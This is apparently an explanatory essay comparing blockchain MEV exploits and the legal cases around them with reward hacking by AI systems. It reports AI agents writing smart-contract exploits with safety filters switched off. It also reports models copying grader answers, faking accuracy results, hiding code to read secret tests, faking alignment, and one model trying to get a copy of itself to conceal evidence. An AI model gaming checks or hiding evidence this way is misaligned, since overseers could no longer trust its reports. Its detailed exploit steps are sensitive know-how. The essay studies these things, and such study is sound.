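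On 17 April 2022, an attacker who already had two proposals in place at the stablecoin protocol Beanstalk took out flash loans. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the loans totaled over $1 billion. The attacker deposited the money, received more than two-thirds of the votes, enacted a change that gave them the protocol's funds, and repaid the loans. At Aave's 2020 rate, borrowing $1 billion would cost $900,000.

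*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by the development team Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million of users' assets. Morris (2022), in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, gives a figure of $182 million, which probably includes Beanstalk's own tokens. He also reports that the team offered the attacker a reward for returning 90% of the money.

Weighting votes by holdings assumes that people with many votes will suffer if the protocol fails, but someone who holds a majority for only one transaction won't. CoinDesk (2022) reported the project leaders' explanation that they had counted votes in a way that didn't resist flash loans.

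The new rules in Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022) weight votes by the Stalk people held when voting opened. Only a group of appointed signers can open a vote, so a borrower can't choose when voting opens. A proposal with more than two-thirds of all votes can pass after 24 hours, while one with a simple majority must wait seven days. Voting takes place off the blockchain, and at least five signers must approve a change before it takes effect.

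These rules are too slow for urgent repairs, so the signers may act without a vote in an emergency. Users must trust signers who are anonymous even to one another, and Beanstalk Farms acknowledged that this brings risks of attack and censorship. In May 2022 it said that voting on the ledger would resume once it had a safe, audited method. Beanstalk's later documentation still describes nine signers, at least five of whom must agree.

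Counting past holdings also means that people who have since sold their tokens can vote, while the buyers cannot. Werner and colleagues point out that delays don't remove the incentive to attack. An attacker with capital can buy votes, hold them through the waiting period, and profit if the funds they gain control of are worth more than the loss on the tokens. The delay does give other users time to notice and withdraw.

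### Agents that find and exploit flaws

The second bZx attack, in 2020, earned $635,000. Qin and colleagues wrote a program that chose the best trade sizes in about 13 milliseconds, and found that the attack could have earned $1.1 million. But a person still had to discover the flaw and work out the sequence of trades. AI agents can now do some of that work, and two projects have measured how much by running the agents on private copies of blockchains.

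For a project of the AI company Anthropic and the research training program MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave AI agents each contract's source code and asked them to find the flaw and write a working exploit. The agents started with a million ETH or BNB (the currency of BNB Smart Chain), so money was no constraint. Between them, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts, for simulated proceeds of $550.1 million.

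Some of the models' training data may have included descriptions of those attacks. Three models together exploited 19 of 34 contracts from cases after their training data ended, worth up to $4.6 million. The best results a year earlier were 2% of cases and about $5,000. Xiao and colleagues calculate that simulated revenue doubled every 1.3 months, but two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million, so the doubling rate depends heavily on when a model first exploited those two. The rise in the success rate is better evidence of growing skill.

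All of these contracts were known to be vulnerable, which a real attacker wouldn't know. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found the same number of new flaws, two, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, cost $1.22 per contract, so the search paid only if the average flaw was worth more than

$1.22 × 2,849 / 2 = $1,738.

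The average revenue per flaw was $1,847, which left a profit of $109. Both the profit and the sample are tiny, but the cost is falling. Xiao and colleagues found that the computation needed for a successful exploit dropped by about 22% every two months. If the cost of a search fell at the same rate for a year, an attacker would break even at about $390 per flaw. An attacker could also save money by skipping unpromising contracts.

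In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 541 past attacks to test separately how well agents detect, exploit and repair flaws. For the exploit task, they gave agents the faulty function and the type of flaw in 200 cases, and compared each agent's profit with the real attacker's. They switched off the models' safety filters where they could. The table shows four of their ten configurations.

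| Model (developer) | Flaws identified | Exploit score | Simulated profit | Cost per exploit case | Successful patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 37.5% | 43.7% | $57.4 million | $2.39 | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 33.8% | 42.3% | $45.5 million | $4.45 | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 22.6% | 36.6% | $44.7 million | $0.37 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 37.2% | 20.2% | $10.7 million | $14.92 | 1.1% |

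DeepSeek's model earned nearly as much as Opus 4.7 at a twelfth of the cost. Safety filters on the most capable models would therefore offer limited protection if an attacker could get similar results from a cheaper model without filters.

Training data may have inflated these scores too. Opus 4.7 identified 36.3% of the flaws in attacks from before 2025 but only 20.9% in later ones. Its exploit score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Some of the later attacks may also have been in the models' training data. Huang and colleagues count every attack since January 2025 as later than that data, but Xiao and colleagues used June 2025 as the cutoff for Opus 4.5, an earlier model.

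### Why repair lags behind

A patch passed only if it stopped the original attack and still allowed customers' past legitimate transactions. Although agents received the record of the attack, the highest pass rate in the table was 23.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but nearly all of those patches also blocked honest users. During development, before Huang and colleagues tested patches against legitimate transactions, agents submitted patches that rejected every call.

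The scores somewhat exaggerate the difference between attack and repair. An exploit that took half the money earned half the credit, while a patch earned full credit or none. Huang and colleagues also tested patches on a different, smaller set of 94 contracts.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes a rival benchmark, EVMbench, which uses 120 flaws from audit competitions. Its results instead point to discovery as the main bottleneck, ahead of repair. Differences between the tests could explain this. EVMbench requires a full audit report on a project, while CyberChainBench requires only the faulty function and one of five types of flaw. EVMbench also checks repairs against the project's own tests and known exploits, but not against the record of how customers had used the contract.

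### Can developers audit first?

Xiao and colleagues argue that developers should use the same agents to check contracts before release. Developers see the code first and can rewrite it before anybody depends on it, so the weak patching scores matter less at that stage. An agent is also cheap compared with a human review. Trail of Bits' *Beanstalk* (2022) records a review of the repaired protocol that took eight weeks of effort and found 13 issues, three of them high-severity. Developers of contracts that hold a lot of money also have a strong reason to pay for many searches, because users lose the full amount whichever attacker exploits a flaw first, while each competing attacker can expect only part of the proceeds.

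But an audit covers only the code and the attacks the auditor considers. Werner and colleagues list bZx, Harvest and Akropolis, a savings protocol, among the audited protocols that attackers later exploited. Beanstalk had also been audited. Its auditor, Omniscia, said the released code differed from the version it had examined, but the developers disputed this, according to Blockworks. Agents may miss flaws too. The best one in CyberChainBench identified 37.5% of them, and even after repeated runs, a developer can't tell whether a clean result means the contract is safe.

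The timing also favours attackers. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, note that contract code usually can't be changed after release and that transactions can't be reversed. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in CyberChainBench had a mechanism for replacing their code. Even if a developer audits a contract with today's agents, attackers can try again with each new generation of agents.

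Some developers won't audit their contracts, or can't be reached when someone else does. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of the two contracts in which their agents had found new flaws. One didn't reply, and they found no way to contact the other. A volunteer rescued the money in the first contract. Four days after the agents found the flaw in the second, a real attacker took about $1,000 from it.

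A developer can make a contract replaceable so that someone can repair it later. But whoever controls the replacement can also take the money, as Beanstalk's attacker did by borrowing that power. A compulsory delay gives users time to leave before a malicious change takes effect, but it also holds up genuine repairs, and the public proposal for a repair may show attackers where the flaw is.

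## What happens when the bots are the victims, and does the law step in?

People can exploit a trading bot's decision rules just as bots exploit smart contracts. Attackers used bait to take about $25 million from sandwich bots in April 2023 and about $7.5 million in June 2026. US prosecutors brought criminal charges over the first attack, and a court had to decide whether tricking the bots was fraud.

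### A bot's rules are a mechanism too

Like an auction, a sandwich bot is a mechanism. It takes in pending trades and pool prices and produces purchases and sales. The owner writes the rule, but anyone can supply the inputs by sending a transaction or by creating a token and a pool to trade it in. The ledger also shows the bot's past responses. After jaredfromsubway.eth put up $1.14 million to sandwich Vitalik Buterin's sale of less than $5, an observer could conclude that it would commit large sums to almost any trade that fitted its pattern.

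Simulating a trade in advance protects a bot from most immediate losses. It doesn't help if the trade makes money now but leaves the bot exposed later, which the 2026 attacker exploited, or if somebody changes the block after the simulation, as the 2023 attackers did.

### How a bot approved its own loss

Before a contract can take tokens from someone's account, the owner must grant it an approval, which is permission to move up to a stated amount. The approval stays open until the contract uses it or the owner cancels it. Reports from the security firms Blockaid (*The Predator Becomes the Prey*) and CertiK (*JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*) describe how someone collected hundreds of approvals from jaredfromsubway.eth and used them all at once on 20 June 2026.

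1. The attacker created contracts that imitated well-known tokens, including WETH, a token that anyone can exchange one-for-one for ETH. Some of them issued one imitation WETH for each real one paid in.
2. The attacker set up two pools that traded a third, invented token at different prices. It cost 1 imitation WETH in the first pool and sold for about 1.35 real WETH in the second.
3. The bot approved a payment of 0.0074 WETH, bought imitation WETH, traded through both pools and received 0.0086 WETH. The contract collected its payment, which used up the approval.
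4. Nearly a day later, the attacker switched the contracts to a mode in which they issued tokens without collecting the payment, so the approvals stayed open. The switch lasted for only one block, and the attacker paid to have it placed ahead of the bot's trades.
5. The bot kept trading, and the amounts grew until it was approving about 92 WETH per contract. Blockaid counted 423 approvals in 42 transactions.
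6. In a single transaction, the attacker used the open approvals to take 1,474.58 WETH and about $4.9 million in two dollar tokens.

About 54 minutes, or 268 blocks, passed between the first switch and the final theft. Blockaid describes 66 imitation contracts, while CertiK says that the attacker deployed 131 and activated 66, and that the bot had granted approvals to 60 of those 66.

The early profits were real because the attacker had put real WETH into the pools. According to CertiK, the bot's code relied on each contract using its whole approval, but didn't check this or cancel what was left. Cancelling the remainder at the end of every trade would have blocked this attack for a slightly higher fee.

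Blockaid recommends screening contracts before approving them. It sells such a service and says it had flagged the attacker's contracts before the theft. Blockaid also points out that market makers and trading firms grant the same kind of approval, though a firm with a fixed list of tokens and tight limits is harder to bait. A sandwich bot that trades only tokens on a list, however, can't exploit people trading other tokens.

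### Eight bait transactions

The 2023 attackers were Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT and ran an Ethereum validator. They sent eight bait transactions to the mempool when their validator was about to propose a block. Several bots responded with sandwich trades.

A sandwich bot relies on its trades staying together, but Ethereum doesn't guarantee that. The builder only agrees not to split the bundle. Each transaction in the bundle is valid on its own, so anyone who can read the bundle while assembling a block can include the bot's purchase and leave out its sale. MEV-Boost prevents this by having a relay hide the block until the proposer has signed a summary of it.

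The brothers' validator signed a summary in which two important fields contained only zeros. The relay didn't check those fields and released the block's contents. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* explains that the rest of the network rejected the faulty block, which left room for a second one. The brothers kept the bots' purchases in their own block but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens.

A hypothetical example shows why the bots lost so much. A pool without fees holds 10,000 tokens and 10,000 USDC. A bot detects a large pending purchase and buys 9,000 tokens first for 90,000 USDC, leaving the pool with 1,000 tokens and 100,000 USDC. Its strategy depends on the pending purchase pushing the price up further. Instead, the brothers sell 9,000 tokens that they bought earlier and receive 90,000 USDC. The pool again holds 10,000 tokens and 10,000 USDC, and the bot could now sell its 9,000 tokens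 for only about 4,700 USDC.

*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that prosecutors at trial described a bot that had swapped $2.3 million in USDC for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25. The penalty for signing two blocks in one slot was about 1 ETH, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case*. That is too small to deter an attack on a block containing $25 million of other people's unprotected purchases.

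Reports differ on whose relay released the block. Protos' *Code is Law* refers to Flashbots' MEV-Boost relay. But Chowdhary, who quotes from the court's opinion, names Ultrasound, as do BTC-ECHO and UA.News. Flashbots wrote MEV-Boost, which may explain the confusion.

### Charges, a divided jury and an acquittal

Prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024 for wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) and related conspiracies, and called the case the first of its kind. At the trial in October 2025, prosecutor Ryan Nees accused the brothers of a "high-speed bait-and-switch", while the defence called the strategy legitimate in a very competitive market, according to Raymond's *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist*.

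The jury couldn't agree after three days of deliberation, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* quotes a juror saying that finding the appropriate legal standard "was a struggle for us". Bloomberg Government's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025) reported that prosecutors asked for a second trial as early as February 2026. Instead, Clarke granted the brothers' motion for acquittal on 16 November 2026 and closed the case.

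Clarke ruled that prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. A false statement is material if it could influence the person who receives it. Two of the brothers' actions might have qualified as material misrepresentations.

A trader who sends a transaction to the public queue doesn't promise that it will enter a block. Clarke added that no such trader would agree to be sandwiched, so the brothers had not promised to be the bots' victims when they sent the bait transactions.

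The false fields, which were filled with zeros, "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", Clarke wrote, because the relay never examined them. The zeros did make the first block invalid, which cleared the way for the second. But the validators who rejected the first block noticed the fault, so the zeros didn't deceive them either.

A prosecutor could still argue that signing the summary was a promise to publish the block unchanged. Such a promise would need a basis, and Clarke described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The brothers' scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, she wrote, but that didn't make it fraud. BTC-ECHO reports that she relied on appeals-court precedent that even reprehensible conduct is not fraud without deception. The money-laundering charge depended on the fraud, so it failed too.

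The reasoning about the zeros would not have helped the brothers if the relay had checked the fields and they had forged values that passed, because the forgery would then have influenced the relay. The acquittal therefore depended partly on how carelessly the relay's software was written.

Clarke said she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or moral, or whether it violated laws that prosecutors had not invoked. The ruling doesn't make MEV exploits legal in general, because it concerns the evidence in one case and other courts need not follow it. The legality of sandwich attacks was not at issue either, although the supposed victims were carrying them out.

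### The Mango Markets case

The brothers' lawyers relied on an earlier case. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of MNGO, a token issued by the crypto exchange Mango Markets, and borrowed more than $100 million from the exchange against nearly worthless collateral. As in the second attack on bZx, the lender accepted a price that the borrower had just distorted. A jury convicted Eisenberg of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation in April 2024. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

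DL News reports that the judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud partly because Eisenberg had only exploited a flaw in Mango's design, and Mango had no terms forbidding this. The commodities convictions failed on venue, the rule that a trial must take place where an essential part of the crime occurred. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors linked the case to New York's Southern District through a contractor's staff in Manhattan who had helped identify the manipulation, and through an investor in Poughkeepsie who couldn't withdraw tokens. The judge found these links insufficient.

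The second reason leaves open a charge that doesn't depend on a lie. goodcrypto's *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory* argues that sandwiching may in some circumstances count as a "manipulative device" under Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, even without a false statement. It also argues that the Eisenberg decision suggests courts could accept this view. The decision supports that only indirectly, because the commodities convictions failed on venue. If a court did accept the view, operators of sandwich bots would face more legal risk than the people who bait them, because a sandwich makes money by moving the price against a particular trader.

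### Should the law protect an unwritten purpose?

Some argue that courts should not invent duties that an open network's rules don't contain. In their motion to dismiss, published by the law firm Steptoe, the brothers argued that a defendant must have fair notice that conduct is prohibited. Coin Center's *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* opposed the idea that the brothers had committed fraud by falling short of what an honest validator would do. Peter Van Valkenburgh, a lawyer at Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, warned that this theory would let the government write a code of conduct for validators. DeFi Education Fund (2025), another advocacy group, urged the court to acquit the brothers or dismiss the charges.

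Other Ethereum practices show why the worry is reasonable. Proposers who publish blocks late to collect more MEV depart from the protocol's intended timing. Searchers who sandwich users defeat the purpose of a price limit. If defeating a purpose were enough for fraud, prosecutors could choose whom to charge among thousands of validators and bot operators, and nobody could know in advance which purposes the law would enforce.

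The opposing view is that some purposes are obvious enough to need no written rule. Prosecutor Danielle Kudla told the jury that people can't lie to get other people's money, "whether on the phone, online, or on Ethereum". According to prosecutors, the brothers spent months planning how to get around MEV-Boost's protection, so they can hardly have misunderstood what it was for. On this view, a missing check in a program shouldn't make it lawful to take $25 million, just as a bad lock doesn't make burglary lawful.

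The fair-notice argument is weak for people who knew what they were circumventing, but strong for everyone else a general duty of honesty would cover. The acquittal avoids imposing that wider duty but leaves operators to protect themselves. During the hearing on the motion, Clarke asked about the penalty for signing two blocks. One could read the penalty as proof that the protocol forbids the act or as the price of doing it, and the code doesn't show which reading is right.

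Operators can settle some of these questions by writing terms. A relay could require each proposer to promise to sign only valid summaries and to publish the block it has agreed to. A false signature would then break an explicit promise, something courts did not have in the Peraire-Bueno or Eisenberg cases. But terms help only if somebody can find the person who broke them. The 2026 attacker sent 3,000 ETH through Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where money came from, and Blockaid reports that nobody recovered the funds.

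## How far does MEV resemble specification gaming by AI systems?

In the Peraire-Bueno case, the judge distinguished the letter of Ethereum's rules from their purpose. People who train AI systems face the same gap when a program earns a high score in a way they didn't intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI company DeepMind, defines the term as behaviour that meets an objective as written without producing the result its author wanted.

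Their post describes a well-known case from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The program learned by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly. To help it learn, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

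Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of specification gaming by 2020. They attribute many of them to assumptions that the designer didn't notice making. They also argue that precise objectives matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. The lending protocol bZx likewise relied on the unstated assumption that nobody would pay to distort a price, and an attacker exploited it in February 2020.

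The same kind of search also produces results that designers welcome. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a surprising move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that was pivotal against the champion Lee Sedol. MEV bots likewise find both the arbitrage that keeps AMM prices accurate and the sandwich attacks that take money from users. The written rules permit both, but only the arbitrage serves the designer's purpose.

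### How often current systems do it

Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at the reward or the measurement itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on data processing, log analysis, code optimization and file reconstruction. The models could run programs and read files in a workspace laid out like those of common public benchmarks, and some of the files made cheating possible. Thaman says he planted no extra weaknesses.

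In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It came across a file containing the grader's answers and copied them, which took two steps instead of the roughly eight needed to do the task as intended. In another, DeepSeek's R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the checking program, saw that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file.

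The table shows how often five of the models took such shortcuts. The hard variants offer the same shortcuts but need more honest work.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share their architecture and initial training, but V3 was then trained mostly on example answers and R1-Zero with RL. Thaman treats the gap in their reward hacking as strong evidence that heavy RL goes with more reward hacking, but not as proof, since other parts of their training also differed. Within each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranges, models that rely more on RL also hacked more, though they differ in ability from the other models in their range too.

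Thaman describes ten tasks of six steps per model in each family, so a single shortcut would be 1.7% of a family's 60 steps. Several of the published family rates are below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with that sample size. The large gaps between groups of models are more credible than the exact figures.

Shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts when Thaman changed the environment by protecting the grading files, restricting access to other files, varying the intermediate results and checking each step. The success rate barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after).

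Asking agents to behave had much less effect in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of seven more recent agents on machine-learning tasks. *BAITBENCH* planted shortcuts in the tasks and judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted exploits that they had recognized as invalid, so misunderstanding the task can't explain all of the reward hacking. Because the shortcuts were planted, the 57.1% doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

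Reward hacking can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as trying to score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

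| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The scoring rule alone changes the result more than twentyfold.

### Comparing the two

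| | MEV | Specification gaming by AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | Developers of protocols and contracts | The developer who sets the reward, the tests or the instructions |
| Who optimizes | Searchers, builders and proposers, for their own profit | A training algorithm, and then the trained system as it works on a task |
| Feedback | Money, within seconds | A score in training; test results during a task |
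| How exploits spread | Rivals copy them from the mempool and the ledger | Training reinforces them, and the habit may carry over to new tasks |
| What follows a patch | Bots look for another route, such as Solana's private channels | Shortcuts fell sharply in Thaman's test, but he expects subtler ones as models improve |
| Who bears the loss | Users, lenders and pool owners | Developers and users who rely on the score or the work |

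The resemblance is closest in when exploits appear. Thaman argues that a system takes a shortcut when the shortcut is simpler than the honest solution. A simple calculation makes this concrete. Let R be the reward for passing a task, p the chance that a method passes and c its cost in effort. A system that cares only about the score takes the shortcut when

p(shortcut) × R − c(shortcut) > p(honest) × R − c(honest).

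Suppose the reward R for passing is 100 points and each step subtracts one point. An honest solution takes 12 steps and passes 95% of the time, so it is worth 83 points. A two-step shortcut that passes 80% of the time is worth 78, so the system works honestly. On a harder version, the honest solution takes 23 steps and passes 80% of the time, so it is worth 57 and the system takes the shortcut. If the developer then protects the grading files and the shortcut passes only 10% of the time, its value falls to 8. The 12 and 23 steps are Thaman's medians for successful honest work, and the other numbers are invented. A rational attacker on a blockchain similarly compares the expected prize with the cost.

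But the AI systems in Thaman's test didn't take most of the shortcuts. Even R1-Zero took one in fewer than a quarter of the hard tasks. Training had apparently made some models reluctant to take shortcuts, a reluctance the formula doesn't account for. By contrast, jaredfromsubway.eth attacked a sale worth less than $5 because the sale fitted the pattern.

MEV bots also search differently from AI agents, because they can simulate a trade and see the profit before sending it. Thaman found that the agent took shortcuts much more often when a chain of tasks reached its fifth step, the first one it couldn't check for itself. An AI agent may therefore cheat because it is unsure whether its honest work will pass, a motive that hardly applies to a bot that has already found a profitable trade.

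### Whose purpose does the program serve?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every situation, and would align the worker's interests perfectly with the employer's. Real contracts are always incomplete because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and a court can't enforce terms about things that nobody can observe or describe. Reward functions have similar gaps because designers overlook side effects, limit engineering effort, and want some things that no known method can teach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

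Economists who study contracts that leave things out have found that when only some parts of a job can be measured, rewarding those parts can draw effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, encourages them to drill for the test and neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a self-driving car might need a weaker reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that it still cooperates with other drivers, which is harder to measure.

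The comparison with contracts also shows the main difference from MEV. A developer builds an AI system to serve the developer's own goal, so in principle there is no conflict until the stated reward departs from that goal. A searcher's bot has never worked for the people who wrote the exchange's rules. It serves its owner, who openly profits at the user's expense, so when it exploits a flaw in those rules to sandwich a trade, it is working as its programmer intended.

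The nearest MEV equivalent to the circling boat is therefore a bot that fails its owner. In June 2026, jaredfromsubway.eth did so when it pursued small profits and granted approvals that an attacker then used to steal its funds.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) covers cases like that theft, in which another party causes the failure. Manheim defines a multi-agent optimization failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some situations harms its own results because of what others do. His five kinds of failure include accidental steering, in which several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them didn't expect, and failures involving spoofed inputs. The fake tokens that baited the bot look like spoofed inputs, but this is an analogy, since his paper predates the attack by seven years.

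Manheim also describes how the energy company Enron exploited an electricity market. The market's software set prices and production by a known optimization method, so an owner of power plants or lines could schedule maintenance at times that moved prices in its favour. The attackers of bZx had the same advantage, since they could read exactly how its contracts would value collateral. Hiding the rules on a public ledger would remove this advantage, but it would also prevent honest users from checking what a contract will do.

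An ordinary bot's objective is at least readable in its code, but Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that nobody can be sure what modern AI agents are optimizing. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and the model later suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because other rules fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone by the box to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because courts and custom would penalize breaking it. A robot with the same reward would ignore the vase. They conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult such outside norms. Whether the vase matters depends on the setting, since the boxes might hold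 urgent medical supplies or the vase might be sacred, so they don't propose building one community's values into the machine. Ethereum is a warning for this approach, because even human judges found no unwritten duty in its rules that they could enforce as fraud.

### Habits that spread, and permission as a remedy

An AI system that learns to exploit one task may start to misbehave in others, whereas a sandwich bot doesn't start lying to its owner as it gets better at sandwiching. Betley and colleagues, who ran the experiment with insecure code, use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where narrow training in bad behaviour leads to much worse behaviour elsewhere. Thaman summarizes a 2025 study by Anthropic in which a model learned to reward hack during RL on coding tasks. In some evaluations, the model then faked agreement with its developers' aims or behaved in ways that resembled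 sabotage.

One remedy for specification gaming is to permit it during training, which researchers call inoculation prompting. Two teams tested this independently in 2025. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and has co-authors at the company.

1. They collected programming problems with answers that cheat. Each answer passes the one visible test by returning the expected value, without solving the problem.
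2. They added an instruction to each problem asking for code that works only on that test, so the cheating answer became what the user had requested.
3. They trained a small open model, Qwen 2, to imitate the answers.
4. They removed the instruction and tested the model on new problems, with two extra tests that it couldn't see.

The model solved more problems and cheated less than one trained on the same answers without the instruction. Two of the four instructions tested left it better at programming than before training, although every training answer was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to write in C#, worked much less well.

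Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether permission also limits the spread to other misbehaviour. Training a model on reward hacks, insecure code or odd artistic tastes produced some emergent misalignment, but much less in all three cases when the model was told during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The model still learned the narrow behaviour in the training data. Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction which already explains the bad answer makes it less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general character.

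According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the RL training of its production models. In the paper's experiments, models trained with inoculation prompting could seem well behaved in ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, even if the prompt said the opposite. The effect was weaker, but still present, when models learned from their own answers or from answers that included reasoning, as they probably do in production training.

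In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole almost every time under a training instruction that hinted at it, but almost never once the instruction was removed. That is good news if no such cue appears again, but a developer can't easily list every prompt that might act as one.

Wichers and colleagues also report that the method requires knowing the bad behaviour in advance, that small changes in wording can weaken it, and that it made two of six models more obedient to requests for bad behaviour. They tested it only on models trained to imitate example answers, so their results provide little evidence about RL, where the model finds the hacks itself.

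The comparison between this permission and Ethereum's approved auctions for extraction is only an analogy. In both cases designers permit something they can't easily prevent, partly because a ban may make it harder to see. Some sandwiching on Solana moved into private channels after Jito closed its feed. METR similarly approves of OpenAI's decision not to train models against their written reasoning, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions.

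However, the two permissions serve different purposes. An auction doesn't change searchers' aims, and it lets them keep part of the money for as long as it runs. Inoculation is meant to change what the AI system learns from an act, and the developer withdraws the permission before anyone uses the product. A protocol can't do the same because it can't retrain searchers before users arrive.

Public competition also makes MEV easier to detect. Rival bots copy profitable trades, and the ledger records each one for anyone to study. With AI systems, usually only the developer has the logs. In 28% of the exploits Thaman found in models with visible reasoning, the reasoning contained no explicit rationale, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed them. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies.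 METR would worry more if later models seemed better behaved, because they might have learned to evade the monitors. OpenAI had already told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

### An explicit comparison

In *MEV for AI people*, an undated slide talk, Philip Daian, first author of "Flash Boys 2.0", suggests that blockchains are autonomous enough to count as a kind of AI. He also suggests that researchers could use the adversarial behaviour of blockchain bots, which occurs on a massive scale, to test ideas about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Since the money is real, researchers wouldn't have to assume how participants respond to incentives.

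That is a reasonable case for using MEV to test auctions and other rules for self-interested players. Daian also claims that aligning MEV across different systems would imply aligning AI, but the slides give no argument for this. He calls aligned incentives necessary for alignment but not sufficient. The inoculation experiments show an influence on behavior that incentives leave out. Wichers and colleagues trained models on the same answers with and without one added sentence, and the models behaved differently afterwards. A searcher's response to a rule depends on how much that response pays, so a record of searchers' behavior can't show how an AI system will generalize from the way its trainers described the task.

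## Do markets of AI agents show the same weaknesses?

A searcher's bot responds to the profit a rule offers. An AI agent that buys things for someone responds to prices too, but its training also gives it habits that sellers can discover. Software companies are already building markets for such agents. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. Judging by the blockchain record, the parties most worth watching are whoever sets the order of offers and whoever can see what the buyer wants before the purchase.

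### From search to payment

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which a separate language model agent acts for each customer and each business. A purchase takes four steps.

1. The customer's agent sends a search query and receives a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. It writes to some of them to ask about prices or details that the list leaves out.
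3. Each business's agent replies and can send a formal offer with items, quantities and a price.
4. The customer's agent accepts an offer by paying.

| Step | Who sets the order | What others may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The marketplace, through its ranking | What the customer wants |
| Messages | The customer's agent, by choosing whom to ask first | A budget or deadline, if the agent mentions one |
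| Offers | The businesses, by replying quickly, and the marketplace, by delivering the replies | Each business's price |
| Payment | The marketplace, if two customers want the last item | Which offer won |

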